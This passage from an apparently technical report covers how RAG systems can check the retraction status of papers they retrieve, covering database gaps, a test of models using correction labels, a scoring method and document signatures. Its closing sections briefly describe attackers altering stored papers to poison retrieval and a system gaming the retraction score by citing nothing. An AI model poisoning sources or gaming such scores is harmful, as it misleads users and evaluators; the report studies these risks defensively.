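| PubMed | All in Retraction Watch with a PubMed number | 88.8% | Mohasel Arjomandi |
| OpenAlex | 397 in Retraction Watch, retracted at least two years earlier | 98.7% | Gracia |

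All five figures probably overstate the share of retractions that a database contains, because Sebo and Sebo could not count papers that all three databases had missed, and the last two rows leave out any missing from Retraction Watch. Coverage also varied across nine medical disciplines, from 52% to 97% for PubMed and from 75% to 99% for Retraction Watch.

Searching several databases helps. Retraction Watch missed 63 of the 878 papers, but all 63 were in PubMed or Web of Science. The databases are not independent, though, because Retraction Watch takes some of its entries from PubMed. Salami, McCumber and Schneider, in *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, compared 11 databases with 85,392 items between them and found low agreement on which papers were retracted, even though they compared each database only on papers it covered.

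### Where a lookup fails

The simplest failure is a missing identifier. If a retracted paper has no DOI, Retraction Watch leaves the DOI field blank or enters "unavailable", so a search by DOI cannot find it. The copy in the AI system's collection may also lack an identifier, for example if someone uploaded it as an unnamed PDF.

A preprint of a retracted paper usually has its own DOI, so a search for that DOI may find no retraction notice even though the journal has retracted the published version. NISO asks publishers to consider alerting preprint servers and repositories, but concedes that publishers may not know where all the copies are.

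A retraction recorded in one database may also be missing from another. *Retracted articles* (2026), a post on the forum of the reference manager Zotero, describes an article whose publisher had registered its retraction with Crossref on 1 December 2025. Four months later, Zotero still did not flag it. The poster suspected that Zotero checks only the Retraction Watch data, which apparently did not include the article.

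Retraction records can wrongly mark a paper as retracted or fail to show a retraction. In 2026, one discussion on Crossref's community forum concerned 18 Elsevier articles that may have been marked as retracted by mistake, and another concerned retracted World Scientific papers whose Crossref records had not changed.

A RAG system can add a further delay if it saves each paper's retraction status only when it adds the paper to its collection, because the saved statuses will gradually go out of date. It is safer to store the paper's identifier with every passage and look up the status when somebody asks a question.

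However, the delay before a journal publishes any notice is probably a bigger problem than all these gaps. Suppose that 40 of 100,000 papers have been retracted and a database lists 92.8% of them. It would be missing about three. But in Mohasel Arjomandi's test of biomedical papers that were in good standing at the start, journals retracted about 41 of every 100,000 within the next two years and nine months. These rates come from different sets of papers, but they suggest that someone who finds no retraction should worry less about a missing entry than about a retraction that has not happened yet, which a better database would not help with.

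### Whether models use a correction label

Finding a source's status is useful only if the model then takes it into account. Gracia tested this with official corrections to EU law. The errors they correct can be serious. For instance, the French text of one directive originally required certain records to be kept for at least one year instead of two.

Five models compared the original and corrected passages side by side for each of 59 corrections and chose the one that was correct and applied. Gracia presented each pair in both orders and with three amounts of information.

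| Information in the prompt | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages | 53.4% |
| The passages, the name of the law and the location in it | 53.4% |
| All of this, plus dates and the labels "original text" and "corrigendum" | 92.9% |

A corrigendum is an official correction. Without the labels, the models did little better than guessing and mostly chose based on the order of the passages. The four larger models chose the second passage in 82% to 95% of cases. They picked the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs.

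With the labels, the four larger models chose the corrected version in 99% to 100% of cases, and they were consistent for 235 of the 236 pairs. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, did so in only 65% of cases. A developer who wants to save money by using a small judge should therefore check that it responds to labels.

With labels, the models also corrected most of their earlier mistakes. Gracia had separately asked them about the same corrections without showing them either passage. When a model had given the original, erroneous version from memory, it later chose the corrected one in 48% of cases without labels and 91% with them.

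Gracia acknowledges that the labelled version of the test was easy. The prompt told the models that one passage came from a corrigendum, and the label showed which one. The models didn't have to work out that a correction existed or what it meant for a longer argument.

A retraction would be harder to handle because there is usually no corrected passage to choose. Still, the test shows that a missing label alone can cause failure, since the models' input included the correct text but they could not identify it as correct.

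### A checking procedure

A developer could use retraction records in the following way.

1. When adding a document to the collection, store its DOI and PubMed number with every passage. For a preprint or repository copy, store the journal version's identifiers too.
2. When the system answers a question, list every document it retrieved, including those it does not cite.
3. Look up each identifier in a current copy of the Retraction Watch data, in publishers' reports to Crossref and, for medicine, in PubMed.
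4. If a document has no identifier, search by title and year, and treat any result as a possible match.
5. Read the type, date and reason of the latest entry.
6. Give the judge the result for each document, with the names of the databases and the date of the search.
7. If a source is retracted, test whether the answer depends on it.

The fourth step needs care. In Gracia's search for retracted papers in a training collection, matching by title and year was wrong in five of 150 cases. That error rate is tolerable in a survey of thousands of papers, but a judge should not flag a particular paper as retracted based on its title alone.

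The wording of the result matters as well. A program could use these categories.

| Result of the lookup | Status to report |
|---|---|
| The latest entry is a retraction | Retracted, with the date and reason; do not count as evidence |
| The latest entry is an expression of concern | Under question, with the date |
| The latest entry is a correction | Corrected; check that the collection has the new version |
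| The identifier is valid, but there is no entry | No notice found on this date |
| There is no identifier, or the search failed | Unknown |

No row is labelled "sound", because a retraction database cannot establish that a paper is sound. "No notice found" is weaker evidence that a paper has no expression of concern than that it has no retraction, because Crossref warns that Retraction Watch covers expressions of concern less completely.

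Suppose a system retrieves twenty documents about a blood-pressure drug. One is retracted, sixteen have no notice, and three are PDFs without identifiers. An accurate report would list one as retracted, sixteen as having no notice found, and three as unknown. A simple program might instead report one bad source and nineteen good ones. If the answer depends on one of the unknown documents, somebody should identify that document before relying on the answer.

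Careful wording may not stop judges from trusting an incomplete retraction record, since they trusted an incomplete record of internet standards even when it read only "no replacement recorded". Here too, it would be safer to keep the lookup separate from the judge and have ordinary software report each retraction directly to the user.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. But each lookup takes little compute and the Retraction Watch data are free, so developers have little reason to leave the lookups out.

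### Scoring answers that cite retracted papers

Developers also need a way to measure whether such a procedure works. One option is the retraction-aware score from *Dead Science Walking*, which Kargi Chauhan proposed in June 2026. Suppose an answer uses eight citations to support its claims. Three of the cited papers are retracted, and the answer warns about one of them:

Retraction-aware score = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75

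The paper with the warning does not lower the score. A ninth citation that only describes the history of a retraction would not lower it either, because it supports no claim. Without this exemption, an answer would score lower for explaining that *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's vaccine paper.

Exempting sentences that cite a retracted paper to warn readers about it makes the score harder to compute. Retraction databases show which papers are retracted, but not how a sentence uses them. Deciding that requires reading the sentence, and in an automated test another language model would probably do it.

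Chauhan expects a typical system that cites broadly to score about 0.998, which means one unmarked retracted paper in every 500 supporting citations. A system with twice that error rate would score 0.996. In a test with 1,000 citations, it would be expected to cite only two more unmarked retracted papers than the typical system, so comparing good systems would take a lot of data.

A system can also get a perfect score by citing nothing, or by using a retracted paper without citing it. Evaluators should therefore report the score with a measure of how well the answer supports its claims, and ideally with a removal test. Missing database entries inflate the score too, because a retracted paper that is not in the database counts as an ordinary citation.

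Chauhan also wants AI systems that do research to come with a "corpus card", a short description of the documents they use. The sample card's line for retraction filtering reads "Yes; Crossref and Retraction Watch". The date of the last check would be a useful addition, since a collection filtered in January would still contain papers retracted in March.

### What a signature can prove

Retraction records can't show whether someone has altered a stored copy of a sound paper, but a cryptographic hash can. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If a trusted source publishes the hash of a paper, anyone can check whether their copy is identical.

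Gracia used hashes to show that the study's plans came before its results. A service recorded each plan's hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to backdate, which proves that the plan existed by a certain time. But for three parts of the study, the record is dated 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers have to rely on Gracia's own logs for the order of events. Mohasel Arjomandi also hashed his plan but recorded the hash in his own lab notebook, which gives outsiders less assurance about the date.

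A digital signature adds evidence of a file's origin. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. If journals signed their papers, a RAG system could detect a copy in which an attacker had changed a dose or a patient count. Giri and colleagues' detector missed all poisoning of this kind in its main test.

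An attacker could respond by removing the signature or writing a new document. To stop this, the system would have to reject unsigned documents or trust them less, which would penalise older papers and papers from small journals that do not sign their work. A valid signature from an unknown publisher would also prove little, since anyone can create a key.

A signature also cannot show that a document is true. If *The Lancet* had signed the codeine report in 2006, the signature would still be valid today, because the text has not changed. It would prove that the journal published those words, including the misleading account of the infant's death. Preprints.org could likewise have signed both bixonimania papers, and a judge could then have confirmed that their text was authentic, including the thanks to the crew of the Enterprise.

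A signature on a paper cannot show whether the paper was later retracted. For that, the publisher would have to sign a separate, dated statement of the paper's current status and renew it regularly. Without the date, an attacker could pass off a statement from before the retraction as current.

Finally, a signature normally covers a whole file, but a judge may receive only a passage of a few hundred words. The system would have to verify the paper before splitting it, then store the result with each passage, along with the DOI needed for the retraction lookup.
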